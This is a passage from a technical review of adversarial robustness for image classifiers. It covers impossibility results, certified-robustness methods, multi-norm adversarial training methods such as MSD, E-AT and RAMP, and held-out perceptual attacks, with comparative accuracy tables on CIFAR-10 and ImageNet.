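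Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. In their setup, the features sit on a grid, the strong feature has some random spread, and the spatial attacker can move it to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak ones. A model is vulnerable to this move if it relies on the strong feature and to noise if it doesn't. Any model's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, separate models can keep the error under each attack below 10%, but any single model has an average error of at least about 42.5%, according to a numerical estimate.

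The task is greatly simplified. It has no features that resist both attacks, and its features are independent given the label, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The budgets are just large enough to reverse each kind of feature completely. In another version of the task, Tramèr and Boneh cut the L∞ budget to 1.5η, raised the L1 budget to 3, and found a classifier with at least 65% accuracy under the union of the two attacks.

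### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one type of change for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines two types on the same image, for instance using 30% of one budget and 70% of the other.

Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded changes is no more effective than using the stronger one alone. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values, so a 30/70 mixture moves it by 30% of the first change's full effect plus 70% of the second's. That weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two effects. The argument also holds for networks that behave linearly near each image, but not for all models. The 65% classifier above is non-linear, and a mixed attack defeats it along with every other possible model. The attack uses two-thirds of the L∞ budget to remove the weak features' lean toward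 the label and one-third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero, so no feature indicates the label.

Mixing noise with rotation can help the attacker even when the model is linear. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.1, full-strength noise can reduce the lead by 1, and moving the strong feature can also reduce it by 1. Neither attack succeeds alone. But if the most damaging position is adjacent, the move uses only 2/49 of the spatial budget. The attacker can then add noise at about 96% of full strength and reduce the lead by about 1.96 in total, which is more than the 1.1 needed.

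Experiments on trained networks roughly followed this pattern. Tramèr and Boneh took models trained against two kinds of attack and tested each on 1,000 images. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and attacks | Union | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L∞ and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

They read the L∞ and L1 result as consistent with nearly linear behaviour, although a loss of three points is not negligible. For noise and rotation, union accuracy clearly overstates how well the model would do against an attacker who can combine them.

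### What a certificate proves

The theorems above apply to every possible model on an invented task. A certificate applies to one trained network and one image from a real dataset. It establishes that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\big]>0\quad\text{for every wrong class } j$$

where f gives the network's score for each class and y is the correct one. In words, the correct class stays ahead of every other class under every permitted change. No attack within the budget can then succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

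A verifier only has to prove that the lead never drops below some positive number. It doesn't have to find the exact minimum, which is intractable for large networks. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the verifier's bound may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

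**Interval bounds.** The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each unit in the network could take:

1. Start with the range of each pixel, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε.
2. For each unit in the next layer, work out the lowest and highest possible weighted sum. Positive weights take the low end of their inputs for the minimum and the high end for the maximum, and negative weights do the opposite.
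3. Apply the activation function to both ends.
4. Repeat up to the last layer, and check whether the lower bound on the correct class's lead is above zero.

The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once. Suppose two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.4, with a budget of 0.1. One unit computes their sum, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes their difference, which lies between 0 and 0.4. If the correct class's lead is the sum minus the difference minus 0.5, interval bounds give a minimum of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But the lowest sum requires the first pixel to be at 0.5, and the highest difference requires it to be at 0.7. The true minimum is +0.1, so the network is robust on this image.

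Slower verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases, such as a given unit being on or off, and proving each case separately. De Palma (2026) allowed this procedure up to ten minutes per image in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

**Randomized smoothing.** This method replaces the network with a vote. It adds random noise to the image many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn the result. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

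$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where p is a statistical lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a bound with 99.9% confidence puts p at about 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95. More noise would allow larger radii, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

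The resulting certificate covers the vote, not the underlying network, and has a small chance of being wrong. It is also much weaker for L∞ than for L2. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 2.7/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) derives L∞ certificates more directly but still describes the radii as inherently small.

**Lipschitz bounds.** For L2, developers can also limit how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. If an L2 change of size r can move a two-class score by at most K × r, then an input with a score of s keeps its predicted class within a radius of s/K. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a value for K, but this value is usually far too high unless the architecture is designed to keep it tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presented such networks with one to two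 billion parameters. On ImageNet with an L2 budget of 1, they raised certified accuracy by up to eight points over earlier models of this kind. The networks' certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling.

### What certificates cost in accuracy

Verifiers can rarely prove robustness for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. De Palma trained the same seven-layer architecture twice, once with plain adversarial training and once with a method that combines adversarial examples with interval bounds. The second method also trained the network to match the first network's internal features. The table gives L∞ results on CIFAR-10 in %, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images.

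| Budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | With interval bounds | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | With interval bounds | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

The 0.0% is only a lower bound. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and 41.62%, and the verifier could not narrow that range in the time allowed. The range is much smaller for the network trained with bounds, which averages 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.05% certified accuracy over six training runs and the full test set. Stronger attacks could therefore lower its 36.40% average by at most 1.35 points.

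Getting that precision by training for certificates lowers clean accuracy by 23 points at 8/255 and accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five. At 2/255, the losses are about seven and three points. De Palma's results are the best so far for standard networks with interval-style training, although Lipschitz networks do better at 8/255. All of these results are far below the leaderboard's best score of 73.71%, though that network is much larger and was trained on far more data.

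### Certificates for several norms

A model that needs guarantees for L1, L2, L∞ and every norm in between might seem to need a separate certificate for each. Croce and Hein showed that L1 and L∞ are enough. Any change that escapes both certificates has to be large in the L1 sense and also large in the L∞ sense, which forces it to have a certain minimum size in every norm between them. For L2 this minimum is

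$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

This guarantee holds for any classifier, but the L2 radius it gives is small for images with many pixels. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1, the radius is 0.22, less than half the L2 budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein obtained a larger radius from the structure of the network. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function within each. The decision boundary inside a region is therefore flat. A flat boundary that avoids both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball must also avoid their convex hull, the shape that results from joining every point of one to every point of the other with a straight line. The hull contains much larger L2 balls than the two original balls do. For a norm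 p between 1 and ∞, the guaranteed radius is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\big(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-t+t^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where t is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For L2 this is close to √(ε₁ε∞), and the usual budgets give 0.61, enough to cover 0.5. The number of pixels no longer matters. The catch is that the argument works only up to the edge of the linear region, so both balls have to fit inside it.

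Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to have wide regions and distant decision boundaries. They used much smaller CIFAR-10 budgets than usual: 2/255 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 2 for L1. On 1,000 test images, the network's union accuracy was proven to be at least 35.4%, and attacks showed it was at most 36.2%. Its clean accuracy was 53.0%. A network adversarially trained against all three norms scored 42.9% under attack and 64.6% on clean images, but none of its images could be certified. It may well be the more robust of the two, but we can't tell from these results.

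The evidence settled one comparison, on German traffic signs. The new network had a certified union accuracy of 47.6%, while attacks had already reduced every network trained for a single norm to 42.4% or less. The first figure is a lower bound and the second an upper bound, so the gain on those images is at least 5.2 points, whatever attacks are developed later. Two attack-based scores can't guarantee a gain, because both are upper bounds.

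*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) used larger budgets on CIFAR-10 for L∞ (8/255) and L2 (0.5), with an L1 budget of 1. Its method trains on interval-style bounds for L∞ and L2 and encourages the leads under the two norms to have similar distributions. The columns for the three norms and the union give certified accuracy in %.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
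|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Both, starting from an L∞ model | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Training for one norm gave a certified accuracy of only 6.0% for the union. Loose bounds could explain some of that gap, since true accuracy can be much higher than certified accuracy. Training for both norms raised certified accuracy for the union to 29.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 40.2%. Maini and colleagues reached 47.0% under attack with nearly the same L∞ and L2 budgets and an L1 budget twelve times as large. Because accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, the certified model is at least 6.8 percentage points behind on that measure, even with an easier L1 test.

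### From the proofs to real images

The certified 29.3% is well above the roughly 10% that a model would get by guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. So at these budgets, on these photographs, robustness to L∞, L2 and L1 changes is not mutually exclusive in the strict sense of the impossibility theorem. A milder trade-off could still exist, and larger L1 budgets could make it worse. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distributions are much simpler than real data, but they suggest that current networks learn superficial patterns with similar properties. If so, the theorem might explain the trade-offs seen in experiments without limiting what a better model could do.

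De Palma points out that high certified accuracy for L∞ does not generally guarantee robustness to other perturbations, or even to the same perturbation on images unlike the test set. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an L∞-certified CIFAR-10 model had a certified accuracy of 0.0% against an attacker who can replace a 2×2-pixel patch. The best of their multi-norm models reached 16.0% in the same test.

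The guarantees also depend on the assumptions of the certification method, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes. Methods commonly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, cites work on attacks that exploit this rounding. A certificate also applies only to one set of weights, so a new training run needs new proofs and may get a very different score, which is the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

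## Experiments that train one model against several threat models

Models with certificates for several norms give up a great deal of clean accuracy. Most researchers who want one model to withstand several kinds of change therefore use adversarial training and measure the result with attacks. They keep the usual min-max problem but let the attacker choose from a larger set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\,\in\, B_1\cup B_2\cup B_\infty} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

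B₁, B₂ and B∞ are the sets of changes permitted by the L1, L2 and L∞ budgets. Searching all three sets together is harder than searching one, because a point halfway between a permitted L1 change and a permitted L∞ change often exceeds every budget. The methods differ mainly in how they use ordinary single-norm attacks to handle this difficulty.

### Average loss and worst loss

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies that attack each image separately under every norm. The average strategy trains on all the altered versions, while the worst-case strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss for each image. If an image's losses are 2.0 under L∞, 0.9 under L1 and 0.4 under L2, the worst-case strategy uses only the L∞ version.

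The worst-case strategy matches union accuracy more closely. Under the average strategy, a model can lower its loss by improving against L2 attacks, which it already resisted well, without improving against the norm whose attacks succeed on most images. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as long as adversarial training against one.

Training a model to resist L1 attacks requires a fast way to generate them. Tramèr and Boneh's method, SLIDE, changes all the input values whose gradients are in the top few percent at each step. They used it to train CIFAR-10 models against L1 and L∞ attacks together, and they trained other models against L∞ noise and rotations. Models trained against both attacks in a pair usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against only one.

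The handwritten-digit models did worse. A model trained with gradient-based attacks in all three norms seemed robust to L1 and L2 changes, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. It had learned to resist L∞ changes in a way that masked its gradients for the other norms. Adversarial training can therefore produce gradient masking even when the attacks used in training are strong.

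### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues objected that separate attacks ignore each other: an L1 attack never benefits from what an L∞ step would have found. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single altered image and chooses the norm afresh at each step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take one L∞ step, one L2 step and one L1 step from that point, and pull each result back into its own budget.
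3. Measure the loss of the three candidates and keep the highest.
4. Repeat from step 1.

The three candidates share one gradient calculation, so MSD takes about twice as much compute as single-norm training with the same number of steps. But the published version used 50 steps, and Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying $\ell_{\infty}$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, put its total training time at about ten times that of fast single-norm methods.

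On handwritten digits, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training. It was also easier to tune. In a wide search over training settings, about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% accuracy against four attacks, while only 10% of the worst-case runs exceeded 40%. On CIFAR-10, MSD again came first, but average training beat worst-case training, and Maini and colleagues took this reversal as a sign that neither strategy reliably finds a good balance between norms.

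### One random attack per batch, with learned noise

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) speeds up training by picking one norm at random for each batch of images and running only that attack. Each step takes about as much computation as in single-norm training, and the model is still exposed to every norm over the course of training. On its own, this sampling gave a union accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the average strategy in the paper's tests (34.1%).

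They then added two components. One is a consistency loss, which penalises the model when its predictions for the clean image, the attacked image and a noisy copy disagree. The other is a small network that learns what noise to add. Each training step works as follows:

1. The noise network alters the clean images, staying within the budget.
2. The classifier takes a trial update on these noisy images.
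3. The noise network changes its weights so that the trial classifier would do better on the attacked images.
4. The classifier discards the trial update and takes a real one, using the attacked images and the consistency loss.

The complete method took 8.4 hours to train, compared with 4.5 hours for L∞ training and 16 to 17 hours for the average, worst-case and MSD methods. Most of the improvement in union accuracy came from the consistency loss, which raised it from 35.0% to 40.6% with plain random noise. Learning the noise raised it to 41.4%, and this gain of 0.8 points is about as large as the standard deviation over three training runs, 0.7 points.

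Madaan and colleagues describe their method as significantly better than the alternatives. This is true of average accuracy over the three norms, where their method scored 57.2% and the next best scored 54.1%, but MSD was ahead on union accuracy, with 42.7%. All these figures use an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, so they are not comparable with results for the more common budget of 12.

### A stronger L1 attack

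The L1 scores in this early work were too high. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) traces part of the problem to the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The older attacks first reduced a change to fit the L1 budget and then clipped any values outside that range, which left part of the budget unused.

In an image with two values, 0.8 and 0.3, an attack with an L1 budget of 0.8 might try to add 0.9 to the first value and 0.7 to the second. The older procedure subtracts 0.4 from each change to fit the budget, giving +0.5 and +0.3. But the first value can only rise by 0.2 before it reaches 1, so the final changes are +0.2 and +0.3, which use only 0.5 of the budget. The correct projection applies the budget and the maximum value of 1 together, giving +0.2 and +0.6, which use the whole budget.

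The pixel range also changes the best direction for a step. Without it, using the full L1 budget on one value raises the loss fastest. With it, no value can change by more than 1, so a budget of 12 has to be spread over more than 12 values. Croce and Hein calculated that the best step changes over 24 values on average. The best number depends on the image and the model, but SLIDE uses a fixed number.

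Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adapts as it runs, changing a fifth of all the values at first and gradually concentrating on fewer. It spends the first 30% of its steps searching within three times the permitted budget, the next 30% within twice the budget, and the rest within the budget itself. They combined L1-APGD with L1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to make an L1 form of AutoAttack.

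On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 12, the new suite lowered the L1 accuracy of the MSD model from a published 53.0% to 46.5%. The average-trained model fell from 54.0% to 46.8%, and a learned-noise model from 55.0% to 51.9%. Two other models, trained only for L∞, fell from published L1 scores of 81.2% and 59.6% to 15.1% and 7.6%. The first of these two was retrained with the original code because its weights were not available.

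The correction also lowers MSD's union accuracy, which cannot exceed its L1 accuracy. The published union figure of 47.0% is above the new L1 score of 46.5%, so it must have been too high. The true figure is probably well below 46.5%, because some images that survive the L1 attack will fail under L∞.

L1-APGD was just as useful for training. A model trained with it reached 60.3% L1 accuracy, compared with 7.9% for Maini and colleagues' L1-only model. Croce and Hein suspect that the older attack kept altering about the same number of pixels, so models learned to resist only changes of that kind. There was a slight sign of the same problem with the new attack. Five older attacks together lowered the L1-APGD model's accuracy to 59.7%, so the new suite, which includes L1-APGD, was not quite the hardest test for that model.

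### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, asked whether training needs the L2 attack at all. Their earlier geometric argument suggests that it doesn't: at the usual budgets, a model with flat decision boundaries that resists L1 and L∞ changes also resists L2 changes. Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), therefore uses only L1 and L∞ attacks and runs one of them per batch. When fine-tuning an existing model, it picks L1 with probability

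$$\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are the model's recent error rates under the two attacks. If it gets 90% of images wrong under L1 and 50% under L∞, about 64% of the batches use L1.

Leaving L2 attacks out of training works well at these budgets, even though neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries everywhere. E-AT reached 66.4% accuracy against L2 attacks without training on them. Worst-case training, which includes L2 attacks, reached 66.0%, and training on L2 alone reached 68.7%. Croce and Hein also counted which attack produced the highest loss during worst-case training. It was usually L∞, three to four times less often L1, and almost never L2.

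Each batch needs only one attack, so an epoch of E-AT (one pass through the training images) took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for L∞ training. Fine-tuning an L∞ model with E-AT for three epochs raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, about what the method reaches after 80 epochs from scratch. If the L∞ model is already trained, this takes eight minutes instead of three and a half hours.

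### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, noticed that an L∞ model loses much of its L∞ robustness in the first epoch of fine-tuning on L1 attacks. They added a penalty to prevent this. For each image they prepare an L∞ attack and an L1 attack, and they minimize

$$L_{\max}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty^{(i)}\,\|\,p_1^{(i)}\big)$$

The first term is the worst-case loss over the two attacks. The second term, called logit pairing, pushes the model's prediction under the L1 attack towards its correct prediction under the L∞ attack. Its sum covers the n images that the model still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, and p∞ and p₁ are the model's predicted probabilities under the L∞ and L1 attacks. The weight λ sets the strength of the logit pairing.

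When training from scratch, RAMP also trains two copies of the current model in every epoch, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and compares how each layer's weights changed. If the two changes point in broadly the same direction, RAMP keeps the clean change, scaled down according to how closely they agree. If they conflict, it drops the clean change for that layer. It then updates the weights with equal parts of the remaining clean change and the adversarial change. This method, called *gradient projection*, adds little time. The clean epoch took 6 seconds and the comparison 0.04 seconds, while a standard adversarial epoch took 78 seconds. Overall, RAMP takes more computation than E-AT because it needs two attacks per image, but less than worst-case training with three.

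### How the methods compare on CIFAR-10

The table below gives accuracies (%) for a small network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch. The budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. All rows except the two for RAMP come from Croce and Hein, who used two forms of APGD for each norm. Jiang and Singh tested RAMP with the full AutoAttack suite, which rarely finds many more successful attacks on adversarially trained models.

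| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | – |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Random attack | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| Average loss | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| Worst loss | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
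| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 | – |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 | – |

Training on several norms clearly improves robustness to those norms. It roughly doubles the union accuracy of the best single-norm model, a gain far too large to be explained by weak attacks or random variation. The loss in accuracy on clean inputs and individual norms is moderate. Compared with L∞ training, worst-case training lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and L∞ accuracy by 2.4. Compared with L1 training, it lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and L1 accuracy by 10.9.

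The ranking of the joint methods depends on the measure. Random-attack training and E-AT have the highest average accuracy over the three norms, at 54.2%, compared with 53.4% for worst-case training and MSD. By union accuracy, random-attack training is almost last. L∞ is the hardest norm at these budgets, so it largely determines union accuracy, and the methods that concentrate on the hardest attack do best on that measure.

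The differences between the leading methods are too small to mean much. The union accuracies of the joint methods vary by 0.2 to 0.8 points from run to run, and RAMP's lead over worst-case training is 0.6 points. That lead also requires λ = 5. With λ = 2, the value Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments, the two methods tie at 44.0% union accuracy, although RAMP's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher.

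The attacks used in training also differed between methods. Croce and Hein trained the random-attack and E-AT models with APGD, which they also used for testing, but they trained the average, worst-case and MSD models with PGD and SLIDE. This may explain part of the gap in the L1 column. If so, worst-case training and MSD could do better with the newer APGD.

Three groups have compared average training, worst-case training and MSD, and they disagree about which is best. The last three columns give union accuracy in %.

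| Comparison by | Network | Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Average | Worst | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 40.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 |
| Madaan and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 7.8 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 42.7 |
| Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 43.9 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the budgets and attacks differ between rows. MSD's lead over worst-case training shrinks from 12.1 points to 3.0 and then disappears. Maini and colleagues had reported that worst-case training was hard to tune, and a poor training run may account for much of the original gap. MSD is still faster, taking about two-thirds as long per epoch.

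### Larger networks and other budgets

Fine-tuning makes it practical to use much bigger networks. Croce and Hein started from a large L∞ model with 65.6% accuracy under L∞ but only 8.1% under both L1 and the union. Three epochs of E-AT raised union accuracy to 51.2% but lowered L∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same model with RAMP and got 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 51.6% in their own run of E-AT. RAMP left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 90.6%, so nearly all of the loss was in L∞ robustness.

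On four other CIFAR-10 networks, RAMP beat E-AT by 1.7 to 4.8 points. These comparisons do not show where the gain comes from, because RAMP runs two attacks per image and includes a worst-case loss, while E-AT runs one attack, and Jiang and Singh did not test worst-case training on the large networks. They tested it on the small network, at two unusual sets of budgets. After fine-tuning, worst-case training came within 0.3 points of RAMP both times. RAMP had a clearer lead when they trained from scratch, by 1.5 and 2.7 points.

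The same tests exposed a weakness of E-AT. With the L2 budget raised to 1.5, E-AT trained from scratch reached a union accuracy of only 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for worst-case training and 37.1% for RAMP. Croce and Hein had recommended leaving out the L2 attack only when the geometric argument covers the L2 budget, and here it covers budgets only up to about 0.6. The result confirms that this condition matters and has to be checked again whenever the budgets change.

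All of these scores measure robustness to an attacker who stays within the three norms and uses one per image. They don't measure robustness to kinds of attack the model never trained on, or to attacks that mix two kinds of change. The tests also didn't use attacks designed for the particular model. That omission is probably small for plain adversarial training, but it matters more for designs with extra components, such as Zhang and Wang's router between specialised sub-networks.

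### Results on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes so much computation that early multi-norm work did not use large photographs. Patil and colleagues avoided most of that computation by training only on L∞ attacks and adding random noise to the input. Every ten epochs, they adjusted how much noise each pixel got, with more for the pixels that L2 attacks change most. This adds about 10% to the training time. On ImageNet, the method gave union accuracies of 32% with a ResNet-50 and 35% with a larger ResNet-101, with budgets of 2/255, 2 and 72. The model also adds noise when it makes predictions, so RobustBench would exclude it for having a random component.

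Croce and Hein used budgets of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, which makes the L∞ and L1 tests much harder. One epoch of E-AT took about 13.5 hours, compared with 6 hours for L∞ training. Jiang and Singh later used the same budgets and starting models.

| Network and training | Union | Clean | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, L∞ only | 2.7 | 72.8 | 2.7 | 45.3 | 41.7 |
| + E-AT, run by Croce and Hein | 26.7 | 68.0 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 36.4 |
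| + E-AT, run by Jiang and Singh | 23.4 | 68.4 | 23.8 | 51.8 | 38.1 |
| + RAMP | 29.1 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ only | 0.0 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 29.8 |
| + E-AT, run by Croce and Hein | 21.7 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
| + E-AT, run by Jiang and Singh | 17.8 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 26.9 |
| + RAMP | 20.9 | 55.6 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 25.1 |

Again, a single epoch turns a model with almost no L1 robustness into one that resists attacks in all three norms on a fifth to a quarter of the images, or slightly more with RAMP. Clean accuracy falls by 4 to 7 points. L1 is the hardest norm here, while L∞ is the hardest on CIFAR-10, so a method's balance between norms has to suit the budgets and the dataset.

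RAMP's advantage depends on which E-AT run is the baseline. Jiang and Singh's E-AT runs scored 3 to 4 points lower than the published ones, almost entirely because of lower L1 accuracy. RAMP beats their runs by 5.7 points on XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, and by 3.1 on the ResNet-50. It beats the published scores by 2.4 points on XCiT-S but falls 0.8 short on the ResNet-50. Jiang and Singh used lower learning rates, which may be why their E-AT models gained less L1 robustness in one epoch.

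The newer "union" results in *Generalist++* and *S2O* do not belong beside these numbers, because neither measures a union of three distinct threat models.

### One model for a range of budgets

Related work keeps a single norm but varies the size of the change. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate L∞ models for budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. Each model did best, or very nearly best, at the budget it was trained on. Covering every budget this way would take an unlimited number of models.

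The alternative, the Threat Conditional Network, takes the budget as a second input. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features. Training picks a budget at random, attacks the image within it and gives the model that budget as input. This adds 4.6% more parameters, whereas five separate models would need five times as many as one. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in % for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD.

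| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each budget | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| One model trained at 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| One model, random budgets | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |
| Threat Conditional Network | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |

The network matches or beats the separate models at every budget except zero. Random budgets alone don't achieve this, so the result seems to depend on giving the network the budget.

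But someone has to supply that number when the model is in use. The 93.9% and the 45.2% appear to come from two different settings of the network, each matched to the attack. A defender who doesn't know whether an image has been altered can't choose the right setting for it. Hou and Liu report that the network also works with mismatched settings, but a fair comparison with an ordinary robust model would use one fixed setting for both clean and attacked images.

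Robustness across several L∞ budgets is a different problem from robustness to a union of norms because the budgets are nested. A model that resists every change up to 8/255 also resists the smaller ones, so its union accuracy over the whole range is its accuracy at 8/255. The network mainly recovers accuracy on clean and lightly altered images. Its two-point lead at 8/255 was measured using PGD with 20 steps and could change under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test.

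The results were less favourable on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With a wider network, the conditional model scored 68.5% on clean images, close to the specialised model's 69.8%. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it scored 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained for that budget.

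## Tests with attacks the model was not trained on

The multi-norm models above were tested with the same kinds of attack used to train them. A *held-out attack* is a type the developers did not use in training, so it measures how robust a model is to an attacker who ignores the paper's threat model.

### What the held-out attacks do

Most of the tests draw on a few families of attack:

- *Spatial attacks* move pixels instead of recolouring them. The best known, StAdv, gives each pixel its own small shift and penalises shifts that differ sharply between neighbours.
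- *Elastic attacks* also shift pixels, but they blur the pattern of shifts first, so the picture bends smoothly as if printed on rubber.
- *Colour attacks* such as ReColor replace each colour with a slightly different one and change neighbouring pixels in similar ways.
- *JPEG attacks* alter the numbers that a JPEG file stores, which describe coarse and fine patterns in small patches of the image, and then decode the file.
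- *Perceptual attacks* permit any change, provided that a neural network used as a stand-in for human vision rates the result as close to the original.

These attacks all search with gradients, much as PGD does, but the usual budgets are a poor measure of how visible their changes are. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by 255 levels, far beyond an L∞ budget of 8, yet a person would barely notice.

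### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many of these attacks at once by changing the definition of a small change. They used a distance called LPIPS:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the standard min-max problem but lets the attacker make any change to an image that satisfies d ≤ ε, where d is the distance between φ(x) for the original image and for the altered one. φ(x) is the list of a network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Two images are therefore close if the network processes them similarly.

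Pulling an image back inside such a budget is difficult, because a neural network defines its shape. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), therefore maximises the loss minus a penalty:

$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image within the budget. Training uses a faster version without that search.

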